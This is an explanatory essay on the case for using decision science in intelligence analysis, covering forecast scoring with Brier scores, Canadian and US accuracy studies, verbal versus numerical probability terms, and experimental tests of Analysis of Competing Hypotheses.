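# Dhami, Mandel, Mellers and Tetlock's case for decision science in intelligence analysis

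## What does the 2015 paper recommend, and what practice did it want to change?

Dhami, Mandel and colleagues (2015) argued in *Improving Intelligence Analysis with Decision Science* that intelligence agencies should use decision science, the study of how people judge and choose under uncertainty. They asked the intelligence community (IC), the agencies that analyze intelligence for national security decisions, to score its forecasts regularly, improve them with methods that research supports, and state probabilities in numbers wherever feasible. Intelligence analysts turn collected information into judgments a government can act on, such as whether a regime will survive the year or whether a country is building a weapon. Most of their work is judgment under uncertainty, much of it about the future, and decision science has studied this kind of task for decades.

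The four authors are psychologists. Mandeep Dhami is a professor of decision psychology at Middlesex University in London. David Mandel is a scientist at Defence Research and Development Canada, a government agency, and has studied the accuracy of Canadian intelligence forecasts. Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, both at the University of Pennsylvania, led the Good Judgment Project (GJP). According to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making*, the GJP won a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, launched in 2011. The 2015 article cites GJP results, so the four were partly recommending their own work.

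### Two failures, a law and a directive

US intelligence agencies did not piece together the signs of a plot before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they wrongly judged that the country had weapons of mass destruction. Tetlock and Mellers noted in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011) that critics blamed the agencies for failing to connect the dots before the attacks and for overconnecting them before the invasion.

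The U.S. Congress responded with the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. The act gave the Director of National Intelligence, a new post, 180 days to set up a process for "alternative analysis", or red-team analysis, which challenges a report's conclusions. It also required someone to check that finished reports are timely, objective, politically independent and consistent with proper analytic tradecraft, the methods that agencies teach their analysts. Reviewers must ask whether a report draws on all available sources, describes their reliability, expresses uncertainty properly, separates evidence from assumption and includes alternative analyses where appropriate. These criteria all concern how analysts reason and write, and Congress did not tell reviewers to check later whether the judgments came true.

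The Director's office (ODNI) turned the law into rules for analysts in Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007 and replaced in January 2015, ten months before the article appeared. The 2015 version, *Analytic Standards*, requires analysts to "employ reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias". Under its accuracy standard, one of nine tradecraft standards, analysts should make the most accurate judgments they can and should not avoid difficult ones for fear of being wrong. Each agency must also run a programme that grades reports against the standards. But ODNI prescribes no procedure for recording forecasts and comparing them with events.

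"Reasoning techniques" came to mean structured analytic techniques (SATs), which are step-by-step procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. The best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), in which the analyst rates each piece of evidence against each hypothesis in a matrix and prefers the hypothesis that the evidence contradicts least. Neither the law nor the directive names SATs. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, read both as mandating them, but the mandate is better described as a general demand that agencies chose to meet with SATs. Either way, SATs became a staple of most analytic training programmes, according to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*.

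Hardly anyone had tested these techniques. Tetlock and Mellers wrote in 2011 that there was no evidence for the benefits assumed in compulsory courses. Some of the resistance to testing was on principle. In 2010, colleagues suggested running experiments on ACH. Its developer, the retired CIA officer Richards Heuer, asked in a reply that Mandel and Tetlock reproduce, "Do we really need an empirical analysis of these two points?" The points were that checking evidence for inconsistency, and starting from several hypotheses, generally improve analysis. Heuer thought common sense could settle both.

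In *From Mandate to Results*, Fingar (2024), who led the reforms, remembers them as less of a break than critics suppose. Fingar calls most of the required tradecraft "essentially a repackaging of longstanding approaches and methods", and thinks the law disparaged all analysts for the failings of a few. Fingar's directorate tracked its performance partly through an annual survey of policymakers. Such a survey can show whether readers find the reports useful, but it doesn't measure whether the forecasts were right.

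In 2008 ODNI itself commissioned the outside study that became the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011). Tetlock sat on the committee, and Mandel spoke at its public workshop. The committee found that the IC had never systematically evaluated SATs, and that there were theoretical reasons to expect them both to help and to interfere. As a warning, it cited right-heart catheterisation, which was standard medical practice until a rigorous evaluation found that it raised mortality. The committee told the Director to put numerical probabilities on clearly defined events, keep the forecasts in a database, measure the calibration of individual analysts and hold an "Analytical Olympics" in which analysts and methods compete. Much of the 2015 programme had therefore already been recommended to the Director. The tournament evidence was newer, since IARPA's competition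 had only begun in 2011.

### How to score a forecast

The usual yardstick is the Brier score. Write each forecast as a number from 0 to 1, write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, square the gap, and average over all N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible result, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

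Suppose an analyst gives each of ten events a 70% chance, and seven of them happen. The squared error is 0.3² = 0.09 for each event that happened and 0.7² = 0.49 for each that did not, so the average is 0.21. The analyst has perfect calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. But the analyst shows no discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not, because all ten forecasts are the same. A policymaker can learn from these forecasts that about seven of the events will happen, but not which ones.

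The score splits into parts that show the difference:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + base-rate variance

The last term is the share of events that happened times the share that did not, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. It reflects the mix of questions, and no forecaster can do anything about it. With the same ten events, three analysts might compare like this:

| Forecast for the seven that happened | Forecast for the three that did not | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
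|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |

The analyst in the middle row is slightly underconfident, since every event given a 90% chance happened and no event given a 10% chance did. This analyst is still by far the most useful of the three, so good calibration on its own is a modest achievement.

Some tournament papers use a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2. It adds the squared gap for "yes" to the squared gap for "no", which doubles every score on a two-way question, so 0.21 becomes 0.42 and always forecasting 50% scores 0.5. Comparing scores across papers therefore requires checking which version each one uses.

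All of this needs many forecasts because, as Tetlock and Mellers point out, a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. An event with a 90% forecast sometimes doesn't happen, and the forecast may still have been good. The questions also have to be precise enough that nobody can argue afterwards about whether the event took place.

### Why agencies should keep score

Dhami and colleagues want the intelligence community to monitor its accuracy regularly and quantitatively so that it knows how well it is doing its job, and they expect this to improve oversight. They also argue that monitoring would help analysts learn. Meteorologists, expert bridge players and professional horserace handicappers are all well calibrated, and according to the National Research Council, they all get plenty of good feedback on their judgments. An analyst who writes that a coup is "possible" gets no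 such feedback, whether or not the coup happens.

Accuracy scores would also let agencies test their own practices. According to a National Research Council summary (2011), analysts are often held accountable more for following procedures than for being accurate. This makes sense if the procedures lead to accuracy. To check, Tetlock and Mellers propose comparing analysts' accuracy with the ratings managers already give them for following the official process. If the official theory of good judgment is right, analysts with higher ratings should make more accurate forecasts.

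The political argument concerns a cycle that Tetlock and Mellers call accountability ping-pong. After critics attack an agency for missing a threat, it starts to warn more readily. This produces false alarms, critics attack it for those, and it becomes slower to warn, which leads to the next miss.

Their example is telling unstable authoritarian regimes from stable ones. Some evidence looks the same in both, so an analyst will make errors and can only choose which kind to risk. Lowering the threshold for warning catches more regimes that are about to fall but raises more false alarms about those that are not. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that Tetlock and Mellers draw on, treats this threshold separately from the ability to tell the two groups apart. Blame for past errors shifts the threshold back and forth. To catch more failing regimes with fewer false alarms, analysts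 must get better at telling the groups apart, and an agency cannot find out which methods help them do so unless it measures accuracy.

Scoring forecasts would help protect an agency from being judged on its latest miss alone, because it could show an angry committee its whole record of hundreds of forecasts. The score also gives equal weight to probabilities that were too high and too low, so an analyst who inflates a threat to push a policy will score worse in the long run. Politicians who think a missed attack is far worse than a false alarm can ask for a version that penalises misses more heavily, but they then have to choose the weights themselves, and Tetlock and Mellers doubt that many would want to. Taken literally, zero tolerance for missing a radiological bomb means unlimited tolerance for false alarms, and few politicians want to defend any compromise between misses and false alarms.

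This part of the case is the most speculative. Tetlock and Mellers concede that nobody knows how much room for improvement exists, and they list several ways the first agency to disclose its record could lose. It might get more blame for its mistakes than credit for its candour, its analysts might do worse than prediction markets, and outside critics it invites to compete might win. A good average score might also impress nobody in the week after an attack. The arguments from learning and from testing do not depend on politicians behaving better, and they would hold even if the scores stayed secret.

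### Working on the forecasts or on the people

Dhami and colleagues divide ways of improving accuracy into interventions on data and interventions on behaviour. Interventions on data begin after the analysts have finished, so nobody has to retrain or change habits. An agency can combine several analysts' probabilities, giving more weight to analysts with better records. It can also recalibrate forecasts by using a formula to remove a known bias. If events that analysts put at 70% happen 85% of the time, the agency can move future 70% forecasts towards 85% before the report goes out. Mandel and Tetlock later complained that agencies had given such steps no attention, because every structured analytic technique is designed to support analysts, alone or in a team.

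Work on behaviour means selecting better forecasters, training them and organising them into effective teams. The GJP supplied much of the evidence for this work, which would be a larger change for the agencies. The National Research Council found that agencies typically recruit analysts for subject expertise and reward them for matters such as workflow, and it judged both practices inadequate by themselves.

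Both routes require an agency to score its analysts' judgments for accuracy. Without those scores, it could not weight judgments by track record, measure the bias that a recalibration formula corrects, or select analysts by accuracy. It could, however, adopt scoring without the other measures.

### Words and numbers

Dhami, Mandel, Mellers and Tetlock conclude that procedures for communicating probability with words such as "likely" instead of numbers are ineffective. Readers attach widely different numbers to the same word. Agencies have tried to fix this by standardizing the terms. ODNI, for example, requires analysts to choose from a set list and assigns each term a range, so that "likely" covers 55 to 80% and "very likely" 80 to 95%. Even a reader who knows the list loses information, because "likely" doesn't show whether the analyst meant 55% or 80%. If the event happens, the 55% forecast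 should get a Brier score of 0.20 and the 80% forecast 0.04, where lower is better.

Officials have defended expressing probabilities in words, arguing that numbers would imply more rigour than analysts intend and that verbal terms reflect the uncertainty of the judgment. Tetlock and Mellers reply that readers cannot tell whether "quite possible" means one in ten or seven in ten, and that an analyst who means a range that wide can give it in numbers. They suspect that the preference for words is self-protective, because a vague forecast cannot be proved wrong.

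They take more seriously the objection that intelligence deals in unique events. Analysts can't use past cases to calculate the chance that a third-generation succession in North Korea will go smoothly. They answer that a probability can express a degree of belief rather than a frequency, and that degrees of belief can be scored like other probabilities over many different questions. This answer depends on whether an agency can learn anything about the next event from a score pooled across unlike events. Tetlock and Mellers think it can, because the score measures the forecaster's skill.

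The recommendation is milder than these arguments. Dhami and colleagues ask the IC to use research to improve its verbal terms for probability, and to explore numerical probabilities wherever feasible. Four years earlier, the National Research Council had written that analyses "must include quantitative judgments" of probability. The milder wording lets agencies begin with the reports where numbers would meet the least resistance, but it also lets them decide that numbers are seldom feasible.

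The 2015 article discusses structured analytic techniques (SATs), which are central to official practice, only briefly, calling for fair tests of whether they work. Its authors criticised SATs more fully in later papers. In 2018, Mandel and Tetlock objected that SATs leave many choices to the individual analyst, so two people following the same procedure can reach different answers for no good reason. They also objected that training warns against overconfidence but almost never mentions underconfidence. Analysts who heed the warning may simply move all their probabilities closer to 50%, which helps if they were overconfident but does harm if they were already underconfident. An agency can't tell which problem its analysts have unless it scores their judgments.

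## How accurate are intelligence forecasts, and what is lost by writing them in words?

The fullest record of how accurate intelligence forecasts are comes from Canada. Alan Barnes decided to keep it while running the Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes strategic assessments for the Privy Council Office and other senior officials. Barnes gave his analysts a fixed list of probability words with a number for each, so that "very unlikely" meant 1 in 10 and "almost certain" 9 in 10. The analysts recorded these numbers internally, but readers of the finished reports saw only the words, as Mandel explained in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine. Barnes was already checking the forecasts against events when he met Mandel, who offered to do the statistics.

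### The Canadian record

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored forecasts from reports that 15 analysts wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. The reports contained 3,881 judgments, of which 2,315 were plain forecasts. The rest were explanations or took the form "if X happens, Y is likely". Analysts had put numbers on 1,943 of the forecasts. Two experts from outside the analysts' division looked up what had happened and could clearly say whether about four in five of these had come true. A few further exclusions left 1,514 forecasts.

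The average Brier score was 0.074, against 0.25 for always answering 50%. It splits like this:

0.016 (miscalibration) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.240 (base-rate variance) = 0.074

Giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.240. The analysts' ability to distinguish events that happened from those that didn't reduced that score by 76%. In Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, the reduction was about 20% for the best forecasters. The two groups answered different questions, though, and Mandel warns against declaring an unambiguous victory for the intelligence agencies.

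Calibration was good too. Stated probabilities typically differed from how often the events happened by 12.7 percentage points, mostly because the analysts were underconfident. They gave few forecasts between 40% and 60%, but events they called probable happened more often than they had forecast, and events they called improbable happened less often.

Leaving out the vague forecasts could have made the division look more accurate than it was. When Mandel and Barnes put the ambiguous outcomes back in with partial credit, the score rose only to 0.090. Counting the forecasts without numbers as 50% each gave a score of 0.097.

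Groups of analysts can be compared by how often a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not. Guessing would score 50%. Senior analysts scored about 95% and junior analysts 91%. Scores were 97% for easier forecasts and 91% for harder ones. The gap between senior and junior analysts is encouraging because Tetlock had found no benefit from experience, but with 15 analysts, a few strong individuals could have produced it.

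Analysts were more underconfident on harder forecasts and on those that mattered more to policymakers. By contrast, people are usually most overconfident on hard questions. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts become cautious because they must personally defend their judgments to managers and sceptical officials, whereas experts in academic studies know that researchers will report their forecasts only anonymously and in aggregate.

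A bias this regular is easy to correct afterwards. Mandel and Barnes applied a formula that pushes probabilities towards 0 or 100%, and the typical calibration gap fell from 12.7 points to 4.2. A cruder version, which used only the division's own scale, reduced it to 4.6. But this version turned 75% into 90% and 90% into 100%, so an analyst's "almost certain" would reach the minister as a certainty, and a single miss would then get the worst possible score. Mandel and Barnes also tuned the formula on the same forecasts they used to measure the gain, so it would probably help somewhat less on new ones. And policymakers who already know that a unit is underconfident may be adjusting its forecasts mentally, so the forecasts would be corrected twice.

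### What the record does to the case for scoring

Analysts in this division would have become less accurate if they had heeded the usual warnings against overconfidence. Barnes and Mandel could discover this only by comparing hundreds of forecasts with outcomes, as Dhami and colleagues want every agency to do.

The same record weakens another part of the argument, because reform has less to offer analysts who are already this accurate. Perfect recalibration would have removed 0.016 from the score of 0.074. The other 0.058 comes from imperfect discrimination, which recalibration can't reduce, since it moves every 75% forecast by the same amount whether or not the event is going to happen. A large improvement would have to come from better distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't, which is harder to teach or engineer.

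An obvious objection is that the forecasts were easy. One published example gives a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries will decide to launch an offensive war within six months, and most newspaper readers would have given a similar estimate. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, addressed this objection with a larger set of 3,622 forecasts. They could code 2,013 of these by translating the verbal probabilities into numbers, and again found very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence.

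*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* reports two tests of the objection that easy topics explained the results. If they did, the key judgments that lead a report should have scored worse than the rest, but they did not. Forecasts at 5% or below, or 95% or above, should also have discriminated best, since analysts are surest about easy questions, but they discriminated less well than the others. Even with all 1,609 uncodable forecasts set at 50%, the analysts did far better than various guessing strategies.

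I think these tests rule out the crudest version of the objection, that the average looks good only because so many of the forecasts were trivial. They don't show how much the analysts' expertise or secret information improved the forecasts, because nobody else answered the same questions. An informed outsider who mostly predicted no change might have done nearly as well.

It is also unclear how far one agency's record generalises. Barnes's division had an unusual manager and unusual habits, and writing down a number may make an analyst more careful. In *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) reviewed roughly a decade of the Canadian research and found high accuracy and significant underconfidence whether or not analysts had assigned numbers, which is some reassurance on the last point. But all the forecasts were strategic and made by and for one government.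 Mandel and Barnes would not advise another agency to make its forecasts more extreme until it had studied its own record.

The Canadian researchers scored only forecasts, so their results don't show how well analysts judge hidden facts about the present. This is a larger gap because the most damaging US error, the 2002 judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, was about the present.

### A weaker result, measured through readers

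Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) got a much less flattering result in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*. They used published documents whose forecasts were mostly in words rather than numbers. Nine came from Stratfor, a private intelligence company, and three from Jane's, a defence publisher. Two were the declassified key judgments of US National Intelligence Estimates, the IC's most prestigious reports. Readers, most with years of experience in intelligence or policy, wrote down the probability each text seemed to imply. Other people, who had not seen the documents, judged whether the events had happened.

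The raters could determine whether 187 of the 237 forecast events had happened. The forecasts implied an average probability of 74% for events that happened and 52% for events that did not. The average absolute difference between forecast and outcome was 0.356, where lower is better. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.5, but calling every event certain would have scored 0.385, because 115 of the 187 happened. The 2007 estimate on Iraq's stability barely distinguished events that happened from those that did not, with averages of 62% and 58%. The 2006 estimate on global terrorism did better, with averages of 79% and 54%.

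The documents were, however, about as well calibrated as the Canadian reports, with an average gap of 11 points. The two studies differ almost entirely in discrimination. Part of that difference may reflect different forecasters, since only 63 of the settled events came from US intelligence. Unreliable judgments about what happened would also lower discrimination. Stratfor, for example, forecast that the nuclear crisis would likely end with Tehran "backing down", and reasonable people can disagree about whether that happened. When two raters both gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time.

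The third possible reason is that the studies took their probabilities from different people. The 2014 Canadian study took them from the analyst. Lehner and colleagues took them from readers, so any meaning lost in the wording counted as inaccuracy. Mandel and Irwin found the same effect when they reanalysed the Canadian data. They concluded that accuracy falls substantially if the people who receive the reports rely on their own interpretation of the verbal terms.

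### From "serious possibility" to the standard list

In 1951, a National Intelligence Estimate called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", and a policymaker was unsure what that meant. Sherman Kent, an American historian who became the founding figure of modern intelligence analysis, asked the colleagues who had approved the estimate what odds they had meant. According to Mandel and Tetlock, the colleagues' answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

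A similar misunderstanding occurred ten years later. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of success, but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who drafted the phrase expected readers to take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

The usual remedy is a standard list like ODNI's, which has seven probability bands and two accepted terms for each. An analyst may call anything from 1% to 5% either "remote" or "almost no chance". The list works only if analysts choose words from it and readers know it. Readers already have their own meaning for a word like "likely", and have to replace it with a range printed somewhere else. Analysts could spare them the effort of remembering by printing the range beside the word each time, as in "likely (55–80%)", but ODNI doesn't require this.

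Analysts often don't keep to such lists either. In Barnes's division, which had a list and a manager who cared about it, about 16% of forecasts used terms such as "could" or "might", which nobody could turn into a number. In the later Canadian study, 44% of forecasts were uncodable. A former US analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that only a tiny percentage used ODNI's framework.

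ODNI also lets analysts state a confidence level, meaning how good the basis for a judgment is, but forbids them to put it in the same sentence as a probability. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), written in 2019, describes how years of revised guidance failed to stop analysts and their readers from confusing the two.

### How much accuracy the rounding costs

Even when readers know the list, rounding a forecast to one of its bands loses some information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), including Mellers and Tetlock among the five authors, measured this loss in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 GJP volunteers made on 380 questions. The researchers rounded each numerical forecast to the midpoint of its band, then scored it again. Two bands stand for phrases like "we judge", which mean only that something is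 probably true, and three bands stand for low, moderate and high confidence. The table gives the average increase in the Brier score, so higher percentages mean a greater loss. Superforecasters are the top 2% of each year's forecasters.

| Forecasters | Original Brier score | ODNI's seven bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
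| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Friedman and colleagues correctly conclude that verbal terms consistently sacrifice accuracy, but with ODNI's list most people lose very little, about 0.001 (0.7% of 0.153). The list does well because its bands are narrow at the ends of the scale, where fine distinctions matter most for good forecasters.

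The huge percentages for superforecasters can also exaggerate the loss, because they are measured against very small scores. If someone gives 1% to an event that doesn't happen, the score is 0.0001. Rounding the forecast to 3% makes the score nine times worse, at 0.0009, a difference hardly anyone would notice. Rounding it to 25%, as the two-band system does, gives 0.0625, which is a real loss. The median losses for superforecasters are much smaller than the averages, at 1.7% with ODNI's list and 142% with two bands.

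So cruder vocabularies cause most of the loss in accuracy, and agencies do use them. The IC's January 2017 report on Russian interference in the US presidential election included a seven-band list of probability terms, but Friedman and colleagues point out that its key judgments used none of them. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Putin had tried to help Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence", and readers had to infer a probability from those phrases.

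The rounding exercise also assumes that readers take each word to mean the midpoint of its official band, but Kent's colleagues disagreed widely about what probability a word meant. The losses in the table are therefore a minimum, and I suspect that misreading loses more accuracy than rounding does. If so, the best argument for numbers is that writer and reader would have the same probability in mind, and the added precision matters less.

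### The case for words

Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction", and fears that numbers convey a precision that does not exist. Data from Friedman and colleagues give his concern some support. For each question, they worked out how many equal probability bands forecasters needed before rounding their forecasts to those bands no longer measurably reduced accuracy. The average was 6.1, which makes each band about 16 points wide, too wide to separate 60% from 70% reliably. The average superforecaster could use 11.3 bands of about 9 points each. The method was deliberately conservative, so both averages probably understate how finely people can distinguish probabilities.

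A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief wants to replace ODNI's seven bands with four broader ones, arguing that analysts would use them more and be more accurate. It is plausible that analysts would use them more, but the claim about accuracy conflicts with the GJP data, in which every group's scores worsened when the number of bands dropped from seven to three.

Tetlock and Mellers suggest using numerical ranges, which addresses the worry about false precision. By writing "between 55% and 75%", an analyst can show that they can't tell 60% from 70%, and every reader gets the same estimate. An agency can still score the forecast by using the midpoint. But a range doesn't make the event itself less vague. Forecasters told Lehner and colleagues that a phrase like "backing down" conveys that a government accepts less than it wanted, and that they would lose this meaning by naming a precise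 test. In Barnes's division, about a fifth of the forecasts with numbers still had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst had not defined the event precisely enough.

Kent divided analysts into mathematicians and poets, and many poets are reluctant to put numbers on their judgments. After allowing for overall accuracy, Friedman and colleagues found that education, numeracy and thinking style did not predict which GJP volunteers could make fine distinctions, but an hour of training in probability and working in a team did. However, these volunteers had chosen to forecast in percentages, so the people most averse to numbers were probably not among them. The questions were also short-range, with an average of 76 days to run.

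### What agencies do now

The intelligence community has tried stating probabilities as numbers before. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried giving a percentage for each judgment's probability and a letter for the analyst's confidence in the sources. It dropped the trial, although some later reports still gave chances out of 10.

Directive 203, which contains the official list of probability words, was still in force in July 2026, according to ODNI's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*. ODNI has amended the directive since 2015, and agencies must now train analysts in its standards every year, but the seven bands remain. The directive notes that clear wording "permits assessment for accuracy", but it still doesn't instruct agencies to check forecasts against outcomes.

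Mandel and Irwin wrote in 2021 that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy and so do not know what biases they have. In *Improving Intelligence Analysis* (2023), MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, was still urging the intelligence community to start tracking accuracy systematically. An agency could be doing this in secret, but there seems to be no public account of one that routinely tracks the accuracy of its finished reports.

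Some of the pressure for numbers now comes from inside the agencies. In *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*, a preprint from the methodology lab of Germany's foreign intelligence service (the BND), Jackisch (2026) proposes that analysts give customers a single probability. Analysts would start from how often similar events have happened, then move towards their own judgment of the case by an amount that depends on their confidence. They would rate that confidence by the quantity and quality of the evidence, their expertise and how predictable such events are. This would give confidence levels a defined use and produce a number that someone could later score.

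## Do structured techniques or statistical corrections improve analysts' judgments?

The German proposal would have analysts start from how often similar events have happened. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) has no step for this. Heuer developed ACH to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what people already believe. The chapter that sets it out, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process", although Mandel and Tetlock point out that Heuer never tested it in an experiment.

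### How ACH works, and what could go wrong

An analyst using ACH follows eight steps:

1. List all the possible hypotheses, defined so that only one can be true.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with hypotheses as columns and evidence as rows, and rate how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
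5. Add up the negative ratings for each hypothesis, and tentatively prefer the one whose total is closest to zero.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future events that would support or undermine them.

The fifth step ignores positive ratings, which can produce odd results. Suppose five items of evidence get the ratings 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for hypothesis A, and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for hypothesis B. Four of the five items strongly support A, and only one weakly supports B. But the analyst must prefer B, because its negative ratings add up to −1 and A's add up to −2.

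Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, supporting evidence also counts. Suppose the four supporting items are independent and each is twice as likely to turn up if A is true as if B is true. Together they multiply the odds of A relative to B by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. The fifth item would have to be 16 times as likely under B as under A just to bring the odds back to where they started.

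The idea of counting only contradictions seems to come from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. Popper meant universal claims such as "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami object in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that intelligence questions are mostly about particular cases, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and that a single piece of evidence can rarely rule out either answer.

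They also object that ACH's developers never defined "consistent". One analyst might take it to mean how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and another how likely the hypothesis is given the evidence. These two probabilities can differ greatly. For example, a country preparing to invade will almost certainly move troops to the border, but most troop movements don't end in an invasion.

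Analysts who agree about the evidence can still reach opposite conclusions if they use the rating scale differently. Suppose three analysts agree that five items of evidence count mildly against hypothesis A and three count more heavily against hypothesis B. Each gives A five ratings of −1, for a total of −5. They differ only in how readily they use −2. The first uses it for all three items against B, so B gets −6 and A is favored. The second uses it for two of them, so B gets −5 and the hypotheses tie. The third never uses it, so B gets −3 and is favored.

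Mandel and Tetlock call such unsystematic error "noise" and complain that agencies worry about bias while ignoring noise. Their objection to one-sided warnings about overconfidence also applies to warnings about confirmation bias, since analysts who keep hearing them may start second-guessing every conclusion.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested ACH on 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation, who had worked as analysts for 14 months on average. They randomly chose half to take the organisation's ACH course before the test and told them to use the technique. The other half could work however they liked and took the course afterwards.

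In the task's fictional scenario, a government has captured a man at random from a region with four tribes, two friendly and two hostile, and a truth serum guarantees that his answers are accurate. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population, the percentage of each tribe that had each of twelve characteristics, and which of these the man had. For example, he was under 40, like 90% of the Conda and Dengo tribes but only 10% of the Acanda and Bango. The analysts then gave the probability that he belonged to each tribe.

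| Tribe | Share of population | Probability from the twelve characteristics alone | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 15% | 31% |

The last column comes from Bayes' theorem, assuming the characteristics are unrelated within each tribe. The column before it comes from the same calculation with all four tribes equally common. An analyst who weighed the twelve characteristics perfectly but forgot the tribes' sizes would therefore pick Acanda, the least likely of the four.

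The researchers measured error as the average gap between an analyst's four probabilities and the correct ones. It was 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without, and random answers would have scored 0.33. If ACH made no difference, a difference between the groups at least this large would arise by chance about 14% of the time (p = .14). The experiment therefore doesn't establish that ACH made analysts less accurate, but there was no sign of the promised improvement. ACH also didn't help analysts rank the tribes, a task closer to its official purpose. The average correlation with the correct order was 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without, where 1 would be perfect.

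Much of the error came from a basic failure to make probabilities add up. The man had to belong to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should have totaled 100%, but their total averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. When the same analysts judged only whether he was friendly or hostile, their totals were close to 100%. People tend to give a possibility more total probability when it is split into parts, which psychologists call the unpacking effect.

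ACH did help analysts judge which evidence was useful. They rated how useful each characteristic was for identifying the tribe, and the average correlation between their ratings and actual usefulness was 0.68 with ACH and 0.17 without. But better ratings went with more accurate judgments about the tribes only in the group that didn't use ACH. The researchers suggest that ACH makes analysts compare the hypotheses carefully on each item of evidence but then combine the results with a crude sum.

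*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines the same 50 analysts' written workings from the same experiment, so it isn't a second test. Only 12% of the ACH users took the tribes' sizes into account, against 52% of the others. Nine of the 25 ACH users reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. The right tribe was picked by 36% of the ACH users and 33% of the other group, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

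Only five of the 25 ACH users followed the rule of counting just the inconsistent evidence. Most added up the evidence on both sides. They had taken the official course, and analysts who drop the rule in training are unlikely to follow it in their daily work, though a defender could fairly say that they weren't really using ACH. Even the UK Defence Intelligence manual departs from the rule, by having analysts score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores.

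Most of the untrained group also worked systematically. Twenty of the 25 reorganised the data, and 14 of these drew the kind of matrix used in ACH. Only four counted just the supporting evidence, which is the mistake ACH is meant to prevent.

The task put ACH at a greater disadvantage than some other tasks would, because the tribes differ so much in size. Dhami and colleagues acknowledge that ACH will depart from Bayes' theorem when the starting probabilities are far from equal. But such unequal probabilities are common in intelligence work, since coups and invasions are rare in any given year.

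### Do other experiments agree?

Real analysts seldom get exact percentages from perfectly reliable sources. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, therefore used vaguer evidence. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online to judge six graffiti cases in which the suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. Each case had a background check that used terms such as "likely" and two informants with NATO-style grades for reliability and credibility.

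No case had a right answer, so the researchers checked whether each person's judgments were consistent. The cases came in mirror-image pairs, so someone who gave "gang member" 70% in one case should have given "street artist" 70% in the other. Those matching answers differed by an average of 22 percentage points among people who used ACH and 18 among those who didn't, a small difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = .051). The groups did about equally well on the other consistency checks, such as whether the two probabilities added up to 100%.

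ACH users also gave weight to evidence they considered uninformative. A source they thought no better than a coin toss moved their ratings about a third as much as one they thought infallible. But they had received only a short introduction to ACH, so this is weak evidence about well-trained users.

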